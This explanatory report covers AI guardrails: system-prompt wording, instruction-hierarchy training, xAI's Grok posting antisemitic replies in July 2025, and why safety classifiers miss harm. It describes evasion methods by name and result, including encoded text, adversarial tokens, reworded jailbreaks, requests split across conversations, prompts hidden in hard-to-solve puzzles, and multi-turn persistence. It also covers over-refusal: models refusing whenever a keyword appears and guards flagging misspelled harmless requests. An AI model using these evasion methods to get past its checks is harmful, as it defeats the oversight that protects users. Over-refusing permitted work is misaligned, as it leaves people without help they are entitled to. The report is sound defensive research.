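### Wording, shared blind spots and long conversations

Small changes in how an operator words a rule can matter as much as the choice of model. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain rule with a firmer version that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. When users challenged the rule directly, average compliance with it rose from 78.3% with the plain version to 93.2% with the firmer one. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the rule also prescribed the exact refusal, partly because the marking was stricter and a model now had to give the right refusal as well as keep the rule.

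The effect of the prescribed refusal also varied widely between models. Compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 but rose from 70.6% to 82.0% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B, so an operator that changes models should test its system prompt again. These figures measure how well main models obey rules, and there is less direct evidence about judges. But OpenAI encourages developers to keep revising their policies to improve gpt-oss-safeguard's performance, which suggests that its verdicts also depend on the wording.

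Using the same model to write answers and judge them is convenient, but the judge will probably make some of the same mistakes as the writer. If the model has learned to treat a disguised request as harmless, a second copy may well do the same. ExpGuard used labels from three different companies' models for a similar reason.

Guo and colleagues tested a judge of this kind. Human testers made an OpenAI model break its rules on 11.7% of tasks, and on 7.1% when the same model also judged its answers. The judge seems to have helped, but most of the successful attacks still got past it. With only about 31 successes in one group and 19 in the other, chance may account for some of the difference. The team did not try a different model as the judge, so we can't tell how many attacks were missed because the model had the same blind spots in both roles.

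Long conversations may also weaken a system prompt. A 300-word system prompt may be most of the model's input at the start of a chat, but it is a tiny part after 20,000 words of conversation. A user can also establish a tone or a fictional setting that later answers continue. This weakening is plausible, but McCauley and colleagues tested only single user messages, and Guo and colleagues did not separate long conversations from short ones.

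One possible remedy is to repeat the operator's instructions after the user's message. Guo and colleagues found that this made GPT-5-Mini more likely to obey them but slightly reduced its general ability. Repeating them helped much less after the researchers had trained the model to handle conflicting instructions.

### Training models to rank instructions

Models can be trained to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's version of this training follows its chain of command and ranks text from tools lowest, below the user's instructions.

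Guo and colleagues describe the ranking of instruction sources as a process of elimination. The model starts with every answer it could give and keeps those that satisfy the highest-ranking source's instructions. At each step down the ranking, it keeps only the remaining answers that also satisfy the next source's instructions. If none do, it ignores the conflicting instruction and keeps all the remaining answers.

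For example, OpenAI may forbid recipes for toxic gas, and the shop may require answers in English. A customer who asks which products they should never mix can get a list in English. If the customer asks for a recipe, no answer can satisfy both the customer and OpenAI, so OpenAI's rule takes priority.

Sometimes only part of a request conflicts with the rules. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about how the user's request relates to the system prompt before it answers. The model should then reject the conflicting part and still help with the rest.

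It is hard to train this behaviour without teaching a model to refuse too much. If every training example about passwords involves a secret, the model can score well by refusing whenever the word appears. Guo and colleagues therefore included requests that looked forbidden but were allowed, such as a request for a password that was marked as not confidential in the system prompt. When they left these examples out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

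The researchers also used simple rules that a short computer program could check, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word. Another language model could have judged more complicated rules, but the model in training might have learned to fool it. An attacking model without safeguards wrote the conflicting messages, tried them on the model in training and revised the ones that failed.

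The training made GPT-5-Mini more robust. Across 16 tests, it followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average, up from 84.1%. When it had a safety policy in its system prompt, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though the training had not included judging harmful content. Human testers could keep revising their attacks and earned bonuses for success. They defeated the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model.

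The method produced no improvement when OpenAI's instructions conflicted with an app developer's, and chat quality fell slightly by OpenAI's measures. An automated attacker that learned from its failures also became steadily better at defeating the trained model. All these results come from OpenAI itself and cover one fairly small model.

According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA also lacked conflicts between two goals, such as summarising a document and writing a poem. The paper distinguishes goals from constraints, such as a rule against using a certain word. Adding examples of conflicting goals improved two smaller open-weight models on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, with almost no change on average in how well they handled ordinary ones.

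### Grok in July 2025

Ranking instructions by priority cannot protect users from a bad instruction at the top. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, some of which praised Adolf Hitler. xAI paused Grok's public replies. It also began removing posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, as Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*.

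xAI blamed its own instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, lists three passages that xAI identified as the problem. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

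xAI said it had found these passages by experimenting with the instructions (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). The instruction to match the tone of a post had made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing. The operator's instruction had therefore given strangers' posts more influence over the answer. A model trained to obey its operator first could fail in the same way, because the operator had asked it to follow the thread.

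This is xAI's account, and the old instructions may not be the whole explanation. xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI used the new instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and thinks that Grok's training probably played a part too. xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Neither instruction was among the three passages xAI later blamed.

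There is independent evidence that xAI's instructions could change Grok's answers. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 when it was given the May instructions, but answered when given those from July.

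The July episode followed a similar one in May, when Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said a "rogue employee" had made the change that caused it. With written instructions, a company can respond to a new harm within hours, but one person with access can also change how a chatbot answers everyone.

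## Why do classifiers miss harmful content?

Lowering the threshold lets a classifier catch more harmful messages, but it doesn't address why some of them get low scores. There are five main reasons, and a single miss can involve several.

A harmless example can illustrate all five. Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt for children and hides a prize in one of its 64 rooms. The museum's chatbot has the room number because it also helps the staff. The moderation policy forbids the chatbot from telling visitors, and a small classifier checks questions and answers for anything that would reveal the room.

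### Unfamiliar wording

The museum trained its classifier on a few thousand questions the staff made up. Nearly all the forbidden ones contained the word "prize" or "treasure", so the classifier learned to give those words high scores. When a child asks, "Where did you put the chocolate?", the question contains neither word, so the score is low and the chatbot answers.

A classifier can learn to rely on any feature that usually accompanies harm in its training examples, because the feature helps it match the labels. The "#" that caused false alarms in OpenAI's early classifier was probably such a feature. Relying on these features should also cause misses, because a harmful message that lacks them resembles the safe examples.

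The operator may not notice that a classifier misses unfamiliar wording, since teams often test it on examples set aside from the same collection they trained it on. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages with familiar wording and 30% of those with unfamiliar wording, and that one harmful message in ten has unfamiliar wording. It then catches 88.5% overall, which looks respectable. If the people trying to get past the classifier learn which wording works and all switch to it, that rate falls to 30%, even though nobody has changed the classifier.

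Wording also changes when nobody is trying to evade detection, such as when a drug gets a new street name or a new kind of fraud acquires its own vocabulary. More varied training examples help, though they can't include slang that people haven't invented yet. ExpGuard's questions about finance, medicine and law were an attempt to fill one gap in those examples.

### Half of the exchange

Classifiers can miss harmful content when they check the question and the reply separately. Suppose a chatbot must keep the location of a prize secret. A child types, "I'm in the Egyptian room. Am I warm?" and the chatbot replies, "Very." Together, the two messages reveal roughly where the prize is. An input check that reads only the question may find nothing wrong, because an innocent reply is possible, and an output check that reads only the reply has a single word to judge.

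Many answers, such as "yes", a number or a list of names, can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The question's meaning can also depend on material the classifier never received, such as an attached file, an earlier message or a web page the main model has opened.

Exchange classifiers address part of this problem by judging an answer together with its request. The operator still has to decide how much of the conversation to include. Longer inputs take more computation and can make the important passage harder to detect, as kNNGuard's trouble with long texts suggests.

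### A guard weaker than the model

Another child asks about the prize in Welsh. The main model learned some Welsh from its large training set, but the museum's classifier learned only from English examples, so it gives the question a low score and the chatbot answers it in Welsh. A third child sends a photograph of the floor plan with a question mark drawn on it, which a text-only classifier can't process.

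Guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues point out in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that even Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, is significantly smaller than models like GPT-5 or Gemini. A very large guard model would add considerable delay and cost to every message.

A smaller model has usually learned less about rare languages, specialist subjects and unusual ways of presenting information. The main model may write fluently in many more languages than the eight Llama Guard 4 handles.

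The main model may also work through a problem in many steps before it answers, while a typical guard model reads the text once and classifies it. In small tests by Ball and colleagues, jailbreak prompts got past two public guard models more often, in most cases, when the text took extra work to understand.

### Harm in pieces

A classifier that judges each answer separately can miss harmful information spread across several answers. Suppose a child is looking for a prize hidden in one of 64 rooms. She asks whether it is upstairs, then whether it is in a room with paintings. If each answer rules out half of the remaining rooms, six answers are enough to find the right one. No single answer reveals the room, so the classifier could pass all six. If it blocked only the sixth, the child would already have narrowed the search to two rooms.

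Six friends could each ask one question from their own phones. The museum would then find only one vague question, whether it checked a whole conversation or reviewed an account. It would have to connect the six accounts to see what the group was doing.

Adults can spread a harmful request over a conversation in a similar way. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes conversations that begin with general, educational questions and gradually move towards operational detail.

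Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, described this problem in general terms. The meaning of a complicated text depends on its parts and how they fit together. Someone who knows how they fit can therefore ask for the parts in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that are each ordinary. The filter can classify every function correctly under its policy and still fail to prevent the harm, because it has no access to the other conversations or the user's plan.

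The idea of splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps is older than language models. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described it as a loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. In his example, several robots together poison someone, each carrying out an action that looks innocent to it.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the argument, which is that the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Any useful chatbot will supply the letters of the alphabet, but a user would already need to know the forbidden text to put them in the right order. Assembly from permitted pieces is probably most dangerous when the overall plan is easy to find and the individual pieces are difficult to make.

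### Purpose that the text does not show

Suppose a chatbot receives the message, "I need to refill the prize box. Which room is it in?" Either a member of staff or a clever child could have written it. If both send exactly the same words, no classifier can tell from the text which of them is asking. The same problem arises when Anthropic imagines 1,000 users sending the same message.

Dual-use requests are difficult to classify because their answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a locksmith and a burglar may want to know the same thing about a lock. Often the only evidence of users' purpose is what they write about themselves, and they can easily lie.

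Such evidence also becomes less reliable once people learn that it works. Suppose 100 people ask for the room, of whom 10 are staff and 90 are children. At first, eight of the staff say they are refilling the box, and one child falsely says the same. Eight of the nine people who give this reason are honest, or 89%, so the museum might reasonably accept it. Then more children learn the excuse, and 40 of them use it. Now only eight of the 48 people who give it are honest, or 17%. The classifier still recognises the excuse just as well, but the excuse is no longer good evidence that the person is staff.

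Dutt and colleagues found that many of the harmful answers that got past their filters were educational or analytical in form. That fits the argument, but they deliberately framed some of their test prompts this way, so the finding partly reflects their choice of prompts.

It is not always clear whether a classifier has made a mistake in these cases, because passing the message about the prize box is right if a member of staff sent it and wrong if a child did. The museum can write a policy that treats all senders alike, or it can get evidence from outside the conversation, for instance by making staff log in.

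### Could any filter be complete?

Better examples, more context and a larger guard model should each reduce some of these misses. Several researchers have asked whether any amount of improvement could eliminate them.

A guard can block every forbidden answer by blocking everything, but it is much harder to also pass every permitted answer. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a guard can do both if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether it breaks the policy.

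A short program can check without error whether an answer contains a phrase from a banned list, but for some policies no such program exists. A theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 implies that no algorithm can sort every true statement of arithmetic from every false one. Nor can any algorithm always determine whether a program will eventually perform a harmful action. Watching the program run does not settle this, because a program that has done nothing harmful so far may do something harmful at the next step.

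Every guard makes infinitely many mistakes on policies like these. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The policies that matter most to a moderator concern what a text means or what someone could do with it, and they are often more like these policies than like a list of banned phrases.

But Amer and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to real chatbots, which stop writing at some maximum length. With a limit on length, the number of possible answers is finite, so a list that marked each one as permitted or forbidden would be a perfect guard. Such a list is logically possible but could never be written in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10<sup>500</sup> different sequences of 100 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

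Glukhov and colleagues had made a similar argument about programs and acknowledged the same limitation. They then gave another that also covers answers of limited length. If the model can rewrite an answer in any form that the user can reverse, any innocent-looking answer might be a rewritten version of a forbidden one. If the policy also forbids a text in every form its reader can reverse, a check that reads only the answer has to block everything or nothing.

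This is consistent with the perfect list because the two results rest on different definitions of a policy. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is forbidden depends on what its reader can recover from it, so the same text may be harmless to one person and harmful to another.

The disguise argument assumes that the model can do the rewriting accurately. Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023 that existing models might not be able to, but the assumption has probably become more realistic since. The strict result also applies only to checks that read just the answer. A check that also reads the request may find the instructions for the disguise, but it could still miss harm that someone assembles from several conversations.

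### Less computing power than the model

Neither argument depends on how much computing power the filter has. In practice, filters have much less than the models they guard, which limits them further. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can separate adversarial prompts from benign ones.

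A classifier is like a doorman who can spend ten seconds on each letter, while the model it protects is like the resident, who has all afternoon. Some letters contain crosswords, and the answers to a few of the crosswords spell out a message. The resident has time to solve them and read the message, but the doorman doesn't. Even if he knows that some crosswords carry messages, he can only stop those messages by stopping every crossword.

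Cryptographers believe that certain problems take a minimum amount of time to solve, even if many computers work on them in parallel. If the filter has less time than this and the model has more, a harmful request hidden in such a problem can be readable to the model but not to the filter, however well the filter is designed. The theorem applies to any filter that is much faster than the model, from a list of keywords to a well-trained neural network.

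This result holds only if the filter has to let ordinary prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Ordinary prompts must also be varied enough for a harmful one to blend in. The people who train the filter may send the model as many test prompts as they can, but the filter cannot inspect the model's parameters when it is in use.

The theorem's biggest limitation is that it shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof to find and follow hidden instructions, and they grant that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem also does not show that any particular model on the market is open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, the notes of an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the researchers behind the theorem. Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will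 Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result.

Ball and colleagues have a good reply for cases where an outside body, such as a regulator, wants to impose a filter on models it cannot inspect. The filter has to work for every model a company might build, so a single counterexample defeats any guarantee. They conclude that auditors should have access to models' internals. The reply is weaker for a company that filters its own model, because the filter has to work only for that model, which the company can examine as closely as it likes.

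They also argue that flaws which look artificial in theory tend to turn up in practice. In 2016 someone stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a weakness that people had considered purely theoretical. This is a fair warning, but we can't tell from one famous case how often it happens.

There is more direct evidence that the gap in computing power matters. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers inspired by the theorem got forbidden requests past the filters of Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, because the models could work out the requests and the filters could not. Nobody had designed those models to cooperate with an attacker. The theorem proves that a better filter of the same size would also fail for the model in its proof, but these attacks do not prove the same for Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

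### Stronger filters and a model's internal states

The theorem about prompts does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would make sense, because if people trusted it, they could use it in place of the model, and if they did not, they would need another filter to check it.

That reasoning is persuasive when the main model comes from somebody untrustworthy, but less so when a company checks its own model. A second copy of the model may catch some of the first one's mistakes, as it seemed to do in OpenAI's experiment. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an attacker might be able to fool even an equally powerful filter with inputs designed for it.

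Two variants of the theorem cover stronger filters. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to send it hidden instructions. In both cases, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails if it cannot break the encryption. But somebody would have to build or alter the model to work this way, so these results are more relevant to sabotage than to jailbreak attempts by ordinary users.

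Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about checking answers, and it too holds against filters that run for longer than the model. It concerns harm that is difficult to recognise, such as their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm turn away certain kinds of clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on plainly written instructions for making a toxic gas, which a competent reader can identify at once.

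These proofs do not settle what a provider can do by looking inside its own model. The filters in Ball and colleagues' theorems have no access to the model's parameters or calculations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads some of those calculations, so it can use results it could not have computed itself. Glukhov and colleagues also excluded methods based on internal states from their analysis, though they suspected that the reliability of such methods would be hard to guarantee. The impossibility results therefore do not cover probes, but providers still need evidence that probes work.

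### When a filter gets more tries

Dutt and colleagues tried to measure how more filtering affects real models. They assumed that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. In the simplest version of their experiment, a filter sampled several answers from a model to the same prompt, scored each for risky keywords, and released the one with the lowest score. The table shows the share of released answers that counted as harmful.

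| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

More tries helped at first but then made little difference. Two other kinds of filter showed the same pattern, as did a more elaborate one that combined several checks. Dutt and colleagues interpret this as a "harm floor", a level of harm that limited filtering cannot remove.

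However, a shortage of tries cannot explain the floor. If Llama had a 42% chance of giving a harmful answer on every try, all 16 answers would be harmful only about once in a million times, so a filter that always recognised a harmless answer would almost never fail. The filter in the experiment failed 28% of the time. Either the keyword score often picked a harmful answer when a harmless one was available, or some prompts produced harmful answers nearly every time.

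The simplest filter also had to release one of the model's answers. An ordinary guardrail can refuse instead. A guardrail that refused every time would be useless, but its rate of harmful answers would be zero. The lowest possible rate therefore depends on what the filter is allowed to do as well as on how much computation it can use. Even for filters that must choose an answer, that minimum could be above zero and still be extremely small.

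The measurements are also rough, because a keyword-based program rather than people decided which answers were harmful. The true rates could be higher or lower. The paper only sketches the proofs of its general claims. Its experiment is better evidence that a crude filter gains little from more tries than that all filters have a floor at any particular level.

### Worst cases and ordinary traffic

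A proof that a perfect filter is impossible needs only one case in which a filter fails, so it does not establish how often people will run into such a case. Amer and colleagues show that even when a perfect filter is impossible, there is no minimum rate of error in ordinary use.

Suppose 99.9% of a chatbot's answers come from some finite list, and a guard has the correct label for everything on it. If the guard passes the permitted answers on the list and blocks everything else, it lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks at most one answer in 1,000. A longer list can make this error as small as anyone likes. This proves that such a guard exists, but it doesn't provide a general method for finding the correct labels.

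Unlike ordinary users, attackers look for the cases that a filter gets wrong. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the expected harm per request without using the filter's average error. They multiply the share of requests that come from attackers by the attackers' success rate and by the least harm that a success would do.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time. The filter then lets through 50 harmful answers a day, or 0.0005% of all requests. Those answers would hardly matter if they were all offensive jokes, but they could if even one gave working instructions for a biological weapon.

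## How well do guardrails hold up in tests?

Researchers estimate how often a guard model will fail by collecting prompts, labeling each one harmful or harmless, and counting how often the model's classifications differ from the labels. The estimate depends a great deal on which prompts they choose.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Young's November 2025 tests covered ten public guard models from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. The tests used 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023, and ordinary conversations. The research team wrote the other 145. Each model classified every prompt once.

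Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, classifying 85.3% of the prompts correctly. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute, reached 82.8% and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 reached 81.0%. No other model got above 63%. The smaller of Google's two ShieldGemma models beat the larger one by almost eight percentage points.

The ranking looks very different when the new prompts stand alone. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for five of the models.

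| Guard model | 1,300 public prompts | 145 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

This comparison exaggerates the drop for some models because a smaller share of the new prompts were harmless. The new set had only 10 harmless prompts, compared with about 500 in the public set. A guard model that rarely blocks anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches harmful prompts just as often. Young's figures imply that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it may not have got worse at catching them.

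The three best models did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. A sample of 145 prompts has a margin of error of about eight points, far too small to explain the drop.

Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 may be a better choice against unfamiliar attacks because its accuracy fell least. But that consistency is a weak reason to choose it, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misclassified a third of the harmless ones.

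The new prompts mostly sound professional, as if they came from a consultant checking a company's security or a student writing a thesis, and they contain few alarming words. The guard models did worst on those with a business setting, misjudging 96.8% of them.

But some of these mistakes are debatable. One prompt in the research category asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Another, in a category of ten borderline cases, asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young counts the 88% of borderline prompts that the guard models let through as missed harmful content, yet Anthropic thinks Claude should probably answer the question about chemicals. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but they may all have applied the same wrong standard.

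The study is also limited to single prompts in English, and it leaves out commercial moderation services, whose terms restrict this kind of testing. The sizes it gives for its prompt collections add up to 1,545, not the stated total of 1,445.

### Had the guard models seen the test before?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the prompts later used to test it, or close copies of them. The model can then recognise those prompts without having learned much about harm in general, like a pupil who has practised on the actual exam paper.

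Contamination is a likely cause of Qwen3Guard's fall. The public prompts had been online for years, and developers of guard models look for such material. For example, Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard partly on a public jailbreak collection that also supplied prompts for Young's test. ExpGuard wasn't one of the ten models in that test, but other developers had the same reasons to use the collection.

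Young acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age, and the team wrote them in styles it expected to succeed. A guard model that had never seen the public prompts might still classify the blunt ones more accurately. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier benchmark, attributes failures on new attacks to the narrow range of jailbreaks developers use to build their defences. That narrow range could cause failures even if no test prompts had leaked into the training data.

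One way to separate these explanations is to change the wording of an attack while keeping the harmful requests the same. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a published jailbreak that wraps a request in a fictional scene. The original wording got at most 2% of harmful requests past any of IBM's four Granite Guardian models. The researchers then rewrote the jailbreak without changing its logic, and the same models missed between 29% and 98% of the requests when the attacker could choose the best of five scenes for each.

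Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite Guardian models may have been trained on the original jailbreak or something like it. Comparing the original with a reworded version gives better evidence of this than comparing two unrelated sets of prompts. It isn't conclusive, because the new wording also got past most of the other guard models more often, so it may simply be better at hiding harmful requests.

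### Altered requests

The rewritten jailbreak was part of a larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Bassani and Sanchez tested 15 setups, made up of 13 guard models and Mistral's general-purpose model with two sets of moderation instructions. They started with 100 blatantly harmful requests and altered them in various ways. They made most of the same changes to 100 harmless requests to find out whether a guard model was reacting to the content or just to its unusual form.

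The table shows average results over all 15 models. For misspelled, disguised and encoded text, the attacker could use whichever of several variants worked best on each request.

| Change to the harmful requests | Share missed |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Indirect wording | 30% |
| Misspelled key words | 31% |
| Disguised key words | 42% |
| One adversarial token added | 45% |
| Encoded text | 92% |

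The averages combine some very different results. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 1% of the unaltered requests, but 20% of the misspelled ones and 32% of the indirect ones. It was by far the most popular guard model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with more than a million downloads by February 2025.

A search program finds adversarial tokens, which can be meaningless to a human reader, by looking for ones that change the guard model's verdict. The search uses the guard model's parameters, which are public for every model in the test. Bassani and Sanchez found that adding four tokens got at least 81% of the harmful requests past each model. Some of the models had been trained on examples from the same search method and still failed.

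The Granite Guardian models missed no more than 5% of harmful requests that contained misspellings. But they flagged 7% to 62% of misspelled harmless requests, depending on the model and the kind of mistake, compared with 1% to 3% when the spelling was correct. MD-Judge, a guard model from academic researchers, missed none of the harmful requests placed inside published jailbreak templates, but flagged 89% of the harmless requests in the same templates.

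These models seem to have learned, in part, to flag text because it looks strange. That may be sensible for jailbreak templates, which few people use innocently, but it makes much less sense for spelling mistakes, because it could block people who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. If the experiment had not included harmless requests, the Granite Guardian models would have looked considerably better than they are.

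The experiment didn't test what happens after a request gets past a guard model, when the main model may still refuse the request or fail to understand it. All the prompts were in English, nearly all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers tested no commercial moderation services. They also warn that although 100 blatant requests can reveal a weakness, a good result doesn't prove that a model is robust.

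### Specialist subjects

Most people could recognise the harmful requests in that experiment without any training. Choi and colleagues built a test for harm that a layperson might overlook, using 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law that experts in those fields labelled.

To build the wider dataset, the team collected technical terms from Wikipedia, and three people reviewed them, keeping 2,646. GPT-4o then wrote harmful requests around each term, using the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article as background. The team also created harmless requests from Wikipedia, so that a technical word alone would not reveal whether a request was harmful.

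ExpGuard beat WildGuard on this test by up to 8.9% at judging requests and up to 15.3% at judging answers. It was also competitive with other guard models on eight public tests, so learning specialist vocabulary doesn't seem to have made it much worse elsewhere.

However, ExpGuard's developers reported these results on their own test, and they come from examples made in much the same way as ExpGuard's specialist training examples. Roblox Guard had a similar advantage on Roblox's own test. ExpGuard's results are good evidence that specialist training helps with similar material, but weaker evidence of how well it helps with questions from real patients, investors and lawyers.

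The dataset's labels can be contentious too. One example is a request for ways to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. Choi and colleagues count it as harmful, but note that lawyers do try to choose favourable jurors. Another example concerns a betting strategy that they say isn't always illegal. A guard model could give either example a different label without being clearly wrong.

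### Comparing guard models with one score

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* comes fairly close to giving developers an independent comparison of guard models. It tests specialist guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models on the same 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models tested, but says it did the analysis independently. It also publishes the instructions it used, which makes the work easier to check.

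Its main measure is F1, which has this formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A guard model with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18 out of 100, while the ordinary average of the two is 55.

F1 has two drawbacks for anyone choosing a guard model. It treats precision and recall as equally important, although a crisis service and a fiction-writing app would weigh them differently. It also depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 would be about 92 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are harmful, but about 70 on ToxicChat, where only about 7% are. The model's error rates are the same on both tests, but ToxicChat has many more harmless prompts for each harmful one, so a larger share of the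 model's flags are false alarms.

Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three public datasets, weighting them equally so that the largest doesn't dominate. ToxicChat contributes 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot. XSTest contributes 450 manually written prompts, many of which contain alarming words but are harmless. WildGuardTest contributes 1,699, a mixture of human and machine writing.

Alongside the averages, Artificial Analysis reports the share of harmful prompts that each model catches (recall) and the share of harmless prompts that it allows. Some models catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones, and others do the reverse, so Artificial Analysis declines to name a single best model. These two figures are more useful to an app developer than the overall ranking.

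The instructions given to a guard model can affect its score as much as its training does. Young tried seven instruction formats on five models, and ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Artificial Analysis avoids some of this problem by running each model as its developer recommends. For models that take a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote one broad policy and used it for all three datasets. The datasets use different definitions of harm, so the policy probably suits some better than others.

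All three datasets have been public since 2023 or 2024, long enough for their prompts to have ended up in training data. The comparison also covers only single requests, not the models' answers. Artificial Analysis itself recommends that future tests include whole conversations and tool use.

### When the attacker keeps talking

Someone whose request fails can rephrase it, change the subject for a while or ask for something smaller. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested how 15 commercial models respond to such persistence. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits when customers worry about AI security.

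The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across the 15 models, where the attacker could adapt to earlier answers. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks counted as successful in the test, for seven of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
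| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted single-prompt attacks about equally well, but attacks over several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did poorly on single prompts, yet attacks over several turns succeeded less often against it than against any other model tested. Making Grok reason before it answers halved the rate at which attacks succeeded. App developers may decide whether to use that setting based on speed or cost, without realising that it affects safety.

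Cisco had previously tested eight open-weight models. According to DIGIT, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, with a success rate of up to 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Conley and Chang as saying that closed models show the same pattern. Many do, but in the pair's own test, attacks over several turns succeeded less often than single prompts against all three Amazon Nova models, by at least 26 percentage points.

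Persistence may not explain all of the difference between the two columns. Conley and Chang sorted the single prompts and the conversations into different categories, and they don't establish that both sets contained the same requests. The subjects in one test may have been harder for some models. A cleaner experiment would test the same list of harmful goals both as single prompts and as conversations.

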